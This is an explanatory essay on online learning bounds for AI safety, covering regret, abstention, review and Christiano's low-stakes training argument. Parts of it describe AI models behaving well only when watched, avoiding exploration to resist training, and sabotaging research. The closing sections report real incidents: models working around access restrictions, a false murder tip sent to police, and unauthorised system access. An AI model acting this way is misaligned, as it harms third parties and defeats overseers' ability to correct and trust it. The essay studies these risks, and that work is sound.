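When each decision is a single number, the total violation can stay below a constant. Suppose an agent sets the tone of each email on a scale from 0 to 1, the user reveals the range of acceptable tones afterwards, and some tone is acceptable for all the emails. The agent only uses tones that were acceptable for all past emails. If it misses the range for a new email by 0.1, it can rule out at least a tenth of the scale. The violations therefore add up to at most 1, and the agent can miss by 0.1 or more on at most 10 emails, however many it writes.

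When the learner has more numbers to choose, the algorithm in Sinha and Vaze's *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024) keeps regret to order √T and violation to order √T times a logarithmic factor, even against an adaptive adversary. It combines each round's loss with the violation so far into a single loss and runs gradient descent on it.

A year later, *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) showed how to reduce violations by accepting more regret. For N rules and a β between 0 and 1 chosen by the designer, regret is of order √(T ln N) + T^β and violation is of order T^(1−β) ln N, up to logarithmic factors. For the office agent, β = ½ gives a regret of 363 and a violation of 691, before constants and logarithmic factors. Raising β to ¾ lowers the violation to 69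 but raises the regret to 1,263, so the agent draws a tenth of the objections but does its work noticeably worse.

This exchange isn't always necessary. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) studies a learner that takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies every constraint so far. When a decision consists of two numbers, the learner's regret is still of order √T, but its violation is only of order T^(1/3). With a diameter and slopes of at most 1, the violation over 10,000 rounds is at most 76. Each violation cuts a piece off the region that is still allowed, and the region loses a lot of area if the cut is wide or a lot of perimeter if it is narrow. The total violation is limited because the region starts with a limited area and perimeter.

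In March 2026, the three researchers conjectured that this learner's violation stays below a constant when each decision consists of two numbers. They disproved this in July in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026), where an adversary leads the learner around a series of shrinking circles and repeatedly rules out its current point. The violation over T rounds is then at least of order T^(1/4), where T^(1/4) is 10 for 10,000 rounds. The exponent approaches ½ as decisions include more numbers. Other researchers have proved an upper limit of order √T for decisions with any number of numbers.

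These limits for gradient methods hold on every sequence, so they need no extra step for high confidence. But *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) reports that existing results limit only the expected violation when the constraints are drawn at random. It also reports that nobody has yet found a substitute for using Markov's inequality to turn this into a high-confidence limit, which makes the limit 100 times larger at 99% confidence.

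### Mistakes at the worst time

All three conversions limit only a total, so the surprises can fall on any tasks, including the most important ones. *Online guarantees and AI control* (Christiano, 2016) describes an extreme case in which a predictor is as good overall as any human and can also predict trivial details that look random to people. It gains a point each time it predicts one of these details correctly, and loses a point each time it gives a completely wrong answer to an important question. If the trivial details outnumber the important questions, it can get every important question wrong and still match the best human's total score.

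Suppose 200 of the office agent's 10,000 tasks are important, and the best rule makes its 50 mistakes on routine tasks. An agent that is right on all 9,800 routine tasks and wrong on all 200 important ones makes 200 mistakes, which is within the limit of 236.

Christiano considers this behaviour very unnatural, since a person working with the predictor could easily do better by ignoring it on important questions. He suggests fixing this by comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself, such as every strategy a human could follow while consulting it, though he calls the approach "unsatisfying, to say the least". Swap regret is a limited version of the same idea.

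For the office agent, the designer could add 1,000 rules such as "copy the existing predictor on routine tasks and follow rule n on important ones", and run Hedge on all 2,000. One of the new rules makes no mistakes, so doing well on routine tasks can no longer offset the agent's mistakes on important ones. But Hedge's regret bound for 2,000 rules is 195, which still allows mistakes on almost all the important tasks. The fix works only with a bound that shrinks when the best rule makes few mistakes. Hedge with a high learning rate has such a bound, which here limits the agent to 7.6 expected mistakes.

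Errors may also come at the worst time without any such scheme. *Handling adversarial errors* gives two reasons, which Christiano admits are outlandish. Training might select a model that performs well only as long as its survival depends on it, and behaves differently when the stakes are high. A Bayesian learner might also give weight to hypotheses that match the truth on almost all data but predict a sudden change. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to 1,000 rules, one of which is true, and the other 999 agree with it until the last task, when they are all certain of the wrong outcome. The earlier tasks can't reduce the weight of the false rules, so on the last task the mixture gives a probability of 0.1% to what happens, and the entire 6.9 nats fall on that task. Christiano prefers to build systems that can tolerate a few errors at the worst possible time.

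### The unspent budget

In a later forum discussion of Christiano's plans for training AI systems, a reader objected that an agent's good record proves little. If its regret is 1,000 below the proven bound, its next 1,000 answers may all be wrong without contradicting the theorem. Christiano agreed. Training an agent until its regret reaches the bound would be "extremely infeasible", he wrote, because nobody knows the exact bound and developers would have to find every possible mistake. The agent may incur the remaining regret at any time after deployment, so it has to keep learning from its errors.

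He replied that a good average is enough for some jobs. A developer can repeat a task 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the whole training run. If the task is to test whether another AI system is safe and the tester fails 10% of the time, the developer loses 10% of the tests, but this doesn't mean that the other system fails on 10% of its inputs. His argument doesn't apply to tasks that have to succeed the first time.

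The objection is weaker if someone can inspect the learner's state. The proof for Hedge can start at any task, using the current weights instead of equal ones. Suppose one rule has 90% of the weight after 9,000 tasks. Over the remaining 1,000 tasks, the agent's expected mistakes then exceed that rule's by at most 1.4 + 9.3 = 10.7, however far the agent's regret so far is below the original bound of 186. For a Bayesian mixture, the expected total future divergence is at most log(1/w), where w is the true rule's current weight. But the favoured rule may start to fail, and a neural network has no list of weights over rules from which to calculate such a limit.

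### Limits on timing and importance

A bound on interval regret rules out a long run of errors, but the 45 extra mistakes it allows in any 300 tasks could all happen in one afternoon. A tight bound for very short stretches is impossible. Even for an agent tuned to stretches of five tasks, the limit is 4.9 extra mistakes per stretch.

Weighted losses deal with importance more directly. The regret bound for exponential weights in *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) contains the sum of the squares of each round's largest possible loss, so unimportant rounds add little to it. Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1 on an important task and 0.1 on a routine one. For 200 important and 9,800 routine tasks, the sum of squares is 200 + 98 = 298. Replacing T with 298 in Hedge's bound gives a weighted regret of at most 32. The best rule's 50 routine mistakes have a weighted loss of 5, so the agent makes at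 most 37 expected mistakes on important tasks. The unweighted bound allowed mistakes on all 200, but weighting raises the limit on routine mistakes to 371.

The agent doesn't need to know beforehand which tasks are important. The user can assign the weights afterwards, as long as they don't depend on the agent's random draw and the designer knows roughly the sum of the squared weights.

Weighting becomes less effective as the important tasks become rarer. Even if the agent ignored routine tasks completely, its regret bound on the 200 important ones would be 26, or 13% of them, because it would have only those 200 tasks to learn from. For a single important task, the same formula gives a bound of 1.9 mistakes, though the agent could make at most one.

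## Letting the learner say it does not know

The limits so far apply to an agent that must make a prediction on every task. If the agent can instead say "I don't know", it can ask the user before acting rather than surprise them. This could protect even a single important task, for which a regret bound is useless, provided the agent can tell that it might be wrong.

### Never being wrong

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined the strictest form of this exchange, the *KWIK* framework. An adversary picks the true rule from a known class and then picks an input in each round. The learner either answers or says "I don't know", and it sees the correct output only when it says "I don't know". A run fails if any answer is more than ε from the truth. A KWIK learner must keep the probability of failure below δ, and the number of times it says "I don't know" must be bounded.

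For the office agent's 1,000 rules, the simplest KWIK learner keeps a list of the rules that fit all the user's answers so far. If these rules all give the same answer for a task, the agent uses it. Otherwise, it asks the user. The true rule is always on the list, so the agent is never wrong. Each question eliminates at least one rule, because the rules gave different answers and only one was right. Since the true rule remains, the agent asks at most 999 questions.

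On some lists, no agent that must never be wrong can manage with fewer. Suppose the rules are payment limits of €1, €2 and so on up to €1,000, and the user objects to anything above the limit. The adversary starts with a payment of €1.50. Either answer would be wrong under some rule, so the agent has to ask. The user accepts, which eliminates only the limit of €1. The adversary continues with €2.50, then €3.50, and the agent has asked 999 questions by the time one limit is left. (If the agent could choose the amounts itself, binary search would take 10 questions.)

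Halving makes at most 9 mistakes on the same list because every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, whereas a question may eliminate only one.

The difference can be far greater for larger classes. A learner can learn a rule that requires some of 100 yes-or-no features to be present or absent with at most 101 mistakes. According to Li and colleagues, a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2⁵⁰ questions, or about 10¹⁵. The number of questions also rises when a user's reactions are random. To learn one user's probability of objecting to one kind of task to within 5 percentage points, with 99% confidence, Li and colleagues' method asks 1,060 times.

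### What one mistake is worth

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum used a well-known puzzle in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* to show that allowing a single mistake removes the need for most of the questions. You have two identical eggs and a building with 1,000 floors, and you want to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, you would have to go up floor by floor. With two, you can skip floors with the first egg and, if it breaks, test the skipped floors one by one with the second.

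This takes at most 45 drops. You drop the first egg from floor 45. If it breaks, the second egg needs at most 44 drops for the floors below. If it survives, you have 44 drops left, so you go up another 44 floors, then 43, and so on. These steps cover 45 + 44 + … + 1 = 1,035 floors. In general, m drops cover m(m + 1)/2 floors, so n floors need about √(2n) drops.

The office agent's one mistake is like the first broken egg. Before each prediction, the agent counts how many surviving rules support each answer. It then compares the size of the smaller group with m, which is how many of its 45 questions remain.

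- If the smaller group has at most m rules, the agent gives the larger group's answer. If that is wrong, at most m rules survive, and m − 1 questions are enough to finish without another mistake.
- If the smaller group has more than m rules, the agent asks. Whatever the user says, this eliminates more than m rules.

Asking all 45 questions before the first mistake would eliminate more than 1,035 rules. There are only 1,000, so the agent never runs out of questions.

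With k mistakes allowed, a simpler version of the method needs at most (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) questions for N rules. For 1,000 rules, that is 30 questions with two mistakes and 22 with three. With nine mistakes, the halving algorithm needs no questions. Allowing one mistake instead of none lowers the bound by 954 questions, but allowing a second lowers it by only 15 more. By these bounds, a designer who considers a mistake as bad as 100 questions should allow exactly one.

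Counting rules is impractical for long lists, but Sayedi and colleagues also give fast methods for some large classes. Suppose a task can have any of 100 features, and the user objects if it has at least one unwanted feature. The agent sorts the features into unwanted, harmless and unknown. It is sure of the answer if a task has a feature it knows to be unwanted, or only harmless ones. Otherwise, it asks if exactly one of the task's features is unknown. If several are unknown, it predicts an objection, and if the user accepts the task, they must all be harmless. Each question settles one feature and each mistake settles at least two, so an agent that makes M mistakes asks at most 100 − 2M questions.

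### Ordinary inputs and planted ones

If a payment limit can be any number, a KWIK learner may have to ask forever, because an adversary can always find another amount on which the remaining possible limits disagree. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) notes that even intervals on a line remain unlearnable with abstention when the adversary controls every input.

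Surbhi Goel and colleagues proposed a milder setting in 2023. Ordinary tasks are independent draws from one distribution, but an adversary can plant any number of other tasks among them, and the learner is never told which ones. The learner is penalised for every mistake, but for abstaining only on ordinary tasks. This makes sense if the planted tasks are phishing attempts, which a person should look at anyway. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, suggest that when the learner abstains, a medical case could go to a human reviewer, or a content moderation system could apply a cautious default.

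Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give a learner for the case where the distribution of ordinary tasks is known. For a class of VC dimension d and any positive β, it makes at most

d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes and, on average, 2T/β needless abstentions.

Payment limits have d = 1. With β = 10,000, the agent makes at most 32 mistakes and about two needless abstentions over 10,000 tasks. Without the option to abstain, an adversary could make the agent wrong on every task.

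Payment limits also show how the method works. Let ρ be the probability that an ordinary payment falls in the range where the limit could still be, and let 1 + βρ measure the agent's uncertainty. For each payment in that range, the agent calculates what its uncertainty would be after either reaction. If both results are above three quarters of the current value, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the reaction that would leave more uncertainty, so a mistake reduces the uncertainty by at least a quarter. The uncertainty starts at 10,001 or less and can't fall below 1, so the agent can make at most 32 mistakes. An ordinary payment in the range divides ρ between the two reactions, and both results can then exceed three quarters of the current value only if ρ is below 1/β, so the agent abstains only when ordinary payments hardly ever fall in the range.

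If the agent doesn't know the distribution, it must accept more mistakes or more abstentions. Against an oblivious adversary, Blanchard and colleagues achieve on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) needless abstentions for any α from 0 up to 1. For payment limits and α = ½, that is about 100 of each, before constants. In February, Yu and Blanchard had reached only T^(3/4) of each, or 1,000. They also proved that for some classes with d = 1, every learner makes at least T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions against some adversary. The upper bounds keep the same order even if the agent is never told the right answer after abstaining. Against an adaptive adversary, the new bound for linear rules with two features is over two million at this horizon, so it guarantees nothing.

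All of these results need a perfect rule. In November 2026, Montasser gave the first general guarantees without one. For payment limits, the learner simulates experts that each have two limits, such as €200 and €210, and abstain on any amount in between. It weights the experts much as Hedge does, reducing an expert's weight for wrong predictions but not for abstentions. The two limits are close enough that few ordinary payments fall between them. Both the regret and the number of needless abstentions can be of order T^(2/3), even against an adaptive adversary. For T = 10,000, that is about 464 before constants and logarithms. The method also works for linear rules and some neural networks.

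### Reviewing a random sample

The user can review some of the tasks afterwards instead of answering questions in advance. In *label-efficient prediction*, the learner can find out the correct answer for only about m of the T tasks. The forecaster in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* runs Hedge but requests a review of each task with probability m/T, independently of everything else. After a review, it divides each rule's loss by m/T before updating the weights, which otherwise stay the same.

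As with importance weighting in EXP3, the estimated losses are correct on average, but their squares can be T/m times as large as those of the true losses. Hedge's proof then gives a regret of at most (ln N)/η + ηT²/(2m), and the best learning rate lowers this to

T√(2 ln N / m).

For 1,000 reviews of 10,000 tasks, the regret bound is 1,175. Because the agent scales the losses of all rules equally, we can apply Hedge's sharper inequality to the reviewed tasks alone, which halves the bound to 588. The earlier figure of 1,860 for a 1% review came from the same calculation. If one rule is perfect, the agent can draw at random from the surviving rules, with at most 6.9 expected mistakes on reviewed tasks and 69 overall.

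The average regret per task depends only on the number of reviews. With 1,000 reviews, the textbook bound is 11.8% of tasks, whether there are 10,000 tasks or ten million. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) proves matching upper and lower bounds, so no learner can do much better in general. The reviews must also be unpredictable, because an adversary who knew the schedule could make the agent fail on all the other tasks. At 99% confidence, the textbook's bound rises to about 8,500 mistakes in 10,000 tasks, which guarantees almost nothing.

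The agent can often manage with fewer reviews by requesting them when its rules disagree. Castro, Hellström and van Erven show in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* that about √T reviews, or 100 here, are enough in favourable cases. They also show that their method requests more when it needs them to keep the best worst-case regret.

Asking beforehand is more useful than a review because the answer also prevents a mistake on the current decision. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies a learner that can ask for the best action before k of its T decisions. If it gets no other feedback, its regret is of order T/√k or T²/k², whichever is smaller. For T = 10,000 and k = 1,000, these expressions equal about 316 and 100. A learner that relies on reviews can achieve only the first rate. If the learner that asks beforehand also sees every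 outcome afterwards, its regret falls to order T/k, which is 10 in this example.

### Imitating a person who is not predictable

A KWIK learner asks whenever its rules disagree. That is too strict for an agent that imitates a person whose choices are partly random, because two good models of that person will rarely give exactly the same probabilities. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) lets the agent ask with a probability that depends on how much the models disagree.

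The agent gives each model of the person (the *demonstrator*) a prior weight and updates the weight after every choice it sees the demonstrator make. It then considers only the models whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models that are at least as likely, including the model itself. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks the demonstrator to choose.

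Suppose one model gives a 70% chance of emailing and a 30% chance of phoning, and another gives 50% to each. The agent emails with probability 50%, phones with probability 30% and asks with probability 20%. If every model were certain of one action, the agent would behave like the KWIK learner.

As long as the true model is among those the agent is considering, the agent never independently takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. This is because the agent uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives the action, and the true model gives it zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model always stays in this group with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. For 1,000 equally weighted models, α = 0.00001 makes this probability at least 99%. Their proof does not assume that the environment ever restarts, which matters when a mistake can't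 be undone.

They also prove that the agent asks less and less often. If θₜ is its probability of asking in round t and there are A possible actions, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all rounds is at most

A(24/w + 12)/α³.

For 10 actions and the same 1,000 models, the limit is about 2.4 × 10²⁰, so the agent could ask on every one of its 10,000 tasks and stay far below it.

The agent asked the demonstrator far less often in a simulation with about half a million models. The demonstrator chose restaurants for three fussy clients, who would leave if the choices clearly no longer matched their tastes. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The agent asked 487 times per run on average, and no client left in any run.

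The theorem about rare events is weak too. It guarantees that anything sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the agent, but for 10,000 tasks and the numbers above, "sufficiently unlikely" means a probability below about e to the power of minus 2.9 billion. All the guarantees require the true model of the demonstrator to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many contexts. The designer must also choose α well below that model's prior weight without knowing which model it is.

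### Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar

Apart from random review, these methods rely on the agent to recognise when it might be wrong. Most of them use disagreement between candidate rules as the signal, which fails if all the candidates miss the same problem. Suppose the office agent's 1,000 rules depend only on the recipient and the size of a payment or file. The agent is about to send a regular client a small file that contains another client's data. All the surviving rules predict that the user will accept, so the agent sends it without asking. A KWIK learner's limit on questions still holds when the true rule is missing from the class, but its answers can be wrong.

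Li and colleagues show how a learner can stay wrong even when the right rule is among those it can learn. An agent repeatedly chooses between three routes, whose costs are weighted sums of known features. It takes the middle route, which costs 13, and finds weights that fit this experience perfectly. With these weights, it estimates that each of the other routes costs 14, so it keeps taking the middle route. The top route actually costs 12, but the agent never discovers this because it only checks its predictions for the middle route, which are always right. A KWIK learner would notice that its data don't determine the cost of the top route, and could then try that route.

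A language model has no explicit list of rules to check for disagreement, so an agent built on one may have to rely on the model's own judgement of what it knows. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best models misjudged their competence in more than one in five cases. Newer models may do better. But when a model is wrongly confident, the agent doesn't ask, so a limit on the number of questions it asks is no evidence of safety.

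Random review can catch such errors because it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. If the user reviews a random 10% of tasks, they will first review a confident mistake, on average, the tenth time the agent makes one. The agent can then correct the error only if it can learn a rule that uses the missing feature.

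## Keeping a deployed AI system in training

Reviewing an agent's mistakes helps only if the agent learns from them. If a developer freezes a model at release, its flaws remain until the next version. In 2021, Christiano argued that keeping a deployed system in training can limit the total harm it does, as long as a small number of its decisions can't do much damage. The argument relies on a regret bound. Training can never stop, because the system may at any time incur whatever regret the bound still allows.

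### Low stakes

By Christiano's definition, a setting is *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Two numbers make this precise:

- ρ (rho) is the most that a single decision can cost, assuming that all later decisions are good ones.
- k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining on any one of them takes effect.

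The system can therefore do up to ρk of damage before training corrects it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) calls a setting low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. Christiano aims for the system's total utility over T decisions to be within order ρk√T of what an *aligned* system (one that acts as its users intend) would have achieved.

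The low-stakes assumption is about the system's surroundings rather than its behaviour. It fails if the system could quickly seize resources or tamper with its own training, because later training couldn't repair the damage. Where it holds, developers don't have to anticipate every situation. If the inputs change, the system may make bad decisions for a while, but these do little harm, and training on them corrects the problem.

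### Replacing one decision at a time

The derivation compares what actually happens with a history in which an aligned system makes every decision, using a series of mixed histories in between. Let V(t) be the expected total utility if the deployed system makes the first t decisions and an aligned system makes the rest.

1. V(0) is the utility with aligned decisions throughout, and V(T) is the utility the deployed system really achieves. The harm is V(0) − V(T).
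2. The histories behind V(t − 1) and V(t) are identical until round t. The aligned system makes decision t in one of them and the deployed system makes it in the other. An aligned system then takes over in both, so V(t − 1) − V(t) is the cost of that single decision, which is at most ρ.
3. When we add up these differences over all rounds, everything except the two ends cancels:

V(0) − V(T) = Σₜ (V(t − 1) − V(t)).

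4. Each term compares the deployed system's decision with an aligned system's decision in the same situation. The sum is therefore a regret, with the aligned system as the comparator. If the losses are convex and the comparator is fixed, gradient descent keeps it to order ρ√T when training takes effect at once. Christiano expects much the same argument to work with a delay, for a total of order ρk√T.

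For example, suppose an aligned system would earn $15 from three decisions. The deployed system's first decision is to send an email that annoys a client, which lowers the total to $9 even if every later decision is perfect. Its second decision is as good as an aligned system's, and its third wastes $2. The mixed histories, in which an aligned system takes over after zero, one, two or three decisions, are worth $15, $9, $9 and $7. The three decisions therefore cost $6, $0 and $2, which add up to the total harm of $8.

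This bound limits policy regret, because V(0) replays the whole history with the aligned system in charge. Ordinary regret bounds usually don't limit policy regret when the user reacts to the agent's conduct, but this one does because the cost of each decision includes its effect on everything that follows. Including those effects can make ρ very large. If the first email makes the user reject the agent's work on the other 9,999 tasks, at $5 each, that one decision costs about $50,000, so the setting isn't low-stakes.

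### The bound in dollars

Suppose a good decision is worth $5, a bad one can cost up to $10, and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the regret bound ρk√T is 10 × 100 × 100 = $100,000, ignoring constants. If every decision were good, they would be worth only $50,000 in total. The system would also lose $100,000 by making the worst possible decision every time, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound falls below the total value of good decisions only after 40,000 decisions. At a million decisions, it is $1 million, a fifth of the total value of $5 million.

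The factor k is larger than it needs to be. If the developer retrains the system every 100 decisions, we can treat each block of 100 as a single round. A round can then cost up to ρk, but there are only T/k rounds, so the regret is of order

ρk√(T/k) = ρ√(kT).

| | 10,000 decisions | One million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of good decisions | $50,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Loss if every decision is the worst possible | $100,000 | $10,000,000 |
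| ρk√T | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| ρ√(kT) | $10,000 | $100,000 |

With this rate, the bound falls below the total value after 400 decisions instead of 40,000. The actual constants depend on the algorithm. If the system uses Hedge to choose among 1,000 candidate models and learns after each block what every candidate would have cost, the bound is $18,600 for 10,000 decisions and $186,000 for a million.

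No learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. An adversary can toss one coin for each block of 100 decisions and use the result throughout the block. The system finds out the result only when the block is over, so over 10,000 decisions it effectively faces 100 coin tosses, each with 100 times the usual stakes.

### Learning from late feedback

Outcomes can also arrive one by one, each after a fixed delay. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) traces the optimal rate for this case to a 2002 paper by Weinberger and Ordentlich. If every outcome arrives 99 decisions late, the system can run 100 copies of a learning algorithm in rotation. Each copy makes every hundredth decision and receives the outcome before its next turn. The regret is again of order √(kT), with k = 100.

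A single copy can achieve the same rate by using each gradient when it arrives. Ryabchenko and colleagues split its regret into the regret without delay and a cost for *drift*, which is how far the decision moves while feedback is pending. For gradient descent with slopes of at most G, a step size of η and a delay of d rounds, the drift is at most ηGd. It therefore adds at most ηG²d to the regret of each round, and the total is at most

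D²/(2η) + ηG²T(½ + d), which is lowest at DG√((1 + 2d)T).

For an agent choosing the tone of 10,000 emails, a feedback delay of 100 emails raises the regret bound from 100 to about 1,418. The best step size falls from 0.01 to 0.0007, because an agent that takes large steps on old information overshoots. Orabona improves on a cruder analysis of mirror descent. The main term in the cruder analysis grows with the square of the delay, which leads to a bound of the same form as Christiano's k√T.

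Strongly convex losses lose most of their advantage when feedback is delayed. With a delay of k = 100 rounds and T = 10,000 rounds in total, the optimal regret rates are √(kT) = 1,000 without strong convexity and k ln T ≈ 921 with it. With no delay, they are 100 and about 9.

Delays usually vary, and the bound then depends on their sum. Ryabchenko and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √S + √T, where S is the total delay over all T rounds. Suppose 9,900 outcomes arrive 10 decisions late and the other 100 arrive 5,000 decisions late. Then √S is about 774. The learner can do better by ignoring the 100 very late outcomes and accepting a loss of up to 1 on each, which lowers this part of the bound to about 100 + 315 = 415. A few mistakes discovered very late therefore needn't ruin the guarantee, provided each causes little loss.

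A deployed system usually gets feedback only on the decision it made. Delay adds to the regret caused by this limited feedback instead of multiplying it. With one observed loss per round and a decision that is a single number, the new regret bound is of order √S + T^(3/4), where S is the total delay over all rounds and T is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds and a constant delay of about 100 rounds, each term is about 1,000.

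### A safety case based on debate

A *safety case* gives the reasoning and evidence for believing a system will be safe where its developers plan to use it. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch one for a future AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They consider the danger that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question and let it run for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it does one to two weeks' worth of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

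People may be unable to judge such work directly, so the developers train the agent through *debate*. One copy of the model breaks its answer down into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that imitates human judges settles the smallest claims, and the rewards should make honesty the best strategy. The safety case then needs four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
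2. An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claim 3 uses online learning. The debate evaluates every action the agent takes, and the developers retrain the model every k steps. Buhl and colleagues suggest a total loss of order ρk√T + ρε′T. The second term covers errors that remain even when the agent plays the game well. At $10 per error and ε′ = 1%, this term is $1,000 for 10,000 decisions and $100,000 for a million. It stays at 10 cents per decision however long the system runs, whereas in the usual bounds the regret per decision shrinks.

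For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues estimate how many bad actions effective sabotage would take. Suppose it takes 50, and the agent performs 1,000 actions between resets with an error rate of 1%. The agent then makes 10 errors on average, and 50 are extremely unlikely if errors are independent. But an agent that suddenly starts to behave badly can take up to k bad actions before training responds, so the developers also need k to be below 50. Without the resets, errors from different sessions could add up to successful sabotage.

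Claim 1 requires *exploration guarantees*, and Buhl and colleagues call their absence "a major gap". Training can only reinforce what a model tries, so a model could avoid certain highly rewarded strategies to keep training from strengthening them. The agent that declined every calendar change had the same problem by accident. For claim 2, they expect good human input to be "one of the most challenging parts". They consider claim 3 straightforward if the developers set up the training correctly. They don't say which claim is weakest, but they conclude that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques".

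### Harm that the training signal misses

A regret bound limits only the loss that the training signal measures. If the judges overlook $1 of harm in every decision, the unmeasured harm grows to $10,000 after 10,000 decisions and $1 million after a million, and stays at a fifth of the total value. More training doesn't reduce this share, and may favour decisions whose harm is hard to see. Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to cancel out during training, but not systematic ones.

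Low stakes don't remove this danger. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. The situation can still get steadily worse if nobody understands the steps. He accepts this because he wants to isolate the problem of finding a good training objective. He also concedes that nobody can compute the true loss from a decision whose effects take years to appear. He aims only for the system to do as well as an aligned one by the best estimate available at the time, rather than on every possible sequence of events.

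Debate is one proposed way to improve these estimates, but the evidence for it is mixed. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate has made judges more accurate in experiments where the debaters have information the judge lacks. By 2025, researchers had not extended this result to debaters with little or no such advantage, as when the judge has read the same documents as a more capable AI system.

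### Neural networks and the aligned comparator

Step 4 of the derivation also assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Christiano replies that if gradient descent fails to find the best network, this should hold back aligned and unaligned systems alike. He therefore proposes comparing the deployed system with the best model that training can actually find. He calls the argument for such a bound heuristic, and said in 2021 that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with it. (Later work on networks trained continually tests this more directly.)

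This reply makes low regret plausible, but it gives no number to replace ρk√T. It also changes what the bound means. If aligned models are harder to find than unaligned ones, the best model that training can find may be unaligned, and the deployed system can match it while doing a lot of harm. Christiano answers that any satisfactory alignment method has to include an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find. If so, the regret bound depends on first solving a large part of the alignment problem.

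Exploration causes a similar difficulty, since training may never find a good model that is within its reach if the current model avoids the necessary actions. Buhl and colleagues suggest training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, or estimating that reward by taking the best of many answers from a trusted model. They don't yet know how to turn either method into a robust guarantee.

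The comparator in the derivation also changes over time, whereas the usual bounds assume a fixed one. As the deployed system becomes more capable, Christiano compares it with an aligned system of similar ability. He suggests handling this with bounds that compare the learner with modified versions of itself, as in swap regret. Another option, which he expects to be somewhat harder, is to compare the learner throughout with the most capable aligned model that exists at the end of training. For convex losses, a dynamic regret bound would also work, but it would grow with the distance the comparator moves.

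### How late a correction can be

The last premise is that somebody notices bad decisions soon enough for training to correct them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Some submitted sensitive forms, and others worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

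In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

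It therefore took 72 days just to find the mistake. If the office agent handles 100 tasks a day, it makes 7,200 decisions in that time. With k = 7,200 and the same dollar amounts as before, the bound ρ√(kT) is about $85,000 for 10,000 decisions worth $50,000 in total. The bound would fall below the total value after 288 days. With Christiano's ρk√T, this would take more than 5,000 years. Running more copies of the agent doesn't shorten the 288 days, because they all keep making decisions until the mistake is found.

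The full delay is even longer, since k also includes the time until retraining takes effect. In its October report, Anthropic said it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. The incident doesn't establish a typical value of k, because it is a single case and happened in an automated test rather than in a system learning from its own deployment. Anthropic took longer to notice another incident. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system in January, and that the company found out only in August.

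Faster review might not have caught the false tip. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A reviewer or program that checked only for clear violations of these rules might have given the tip a loss of zero.

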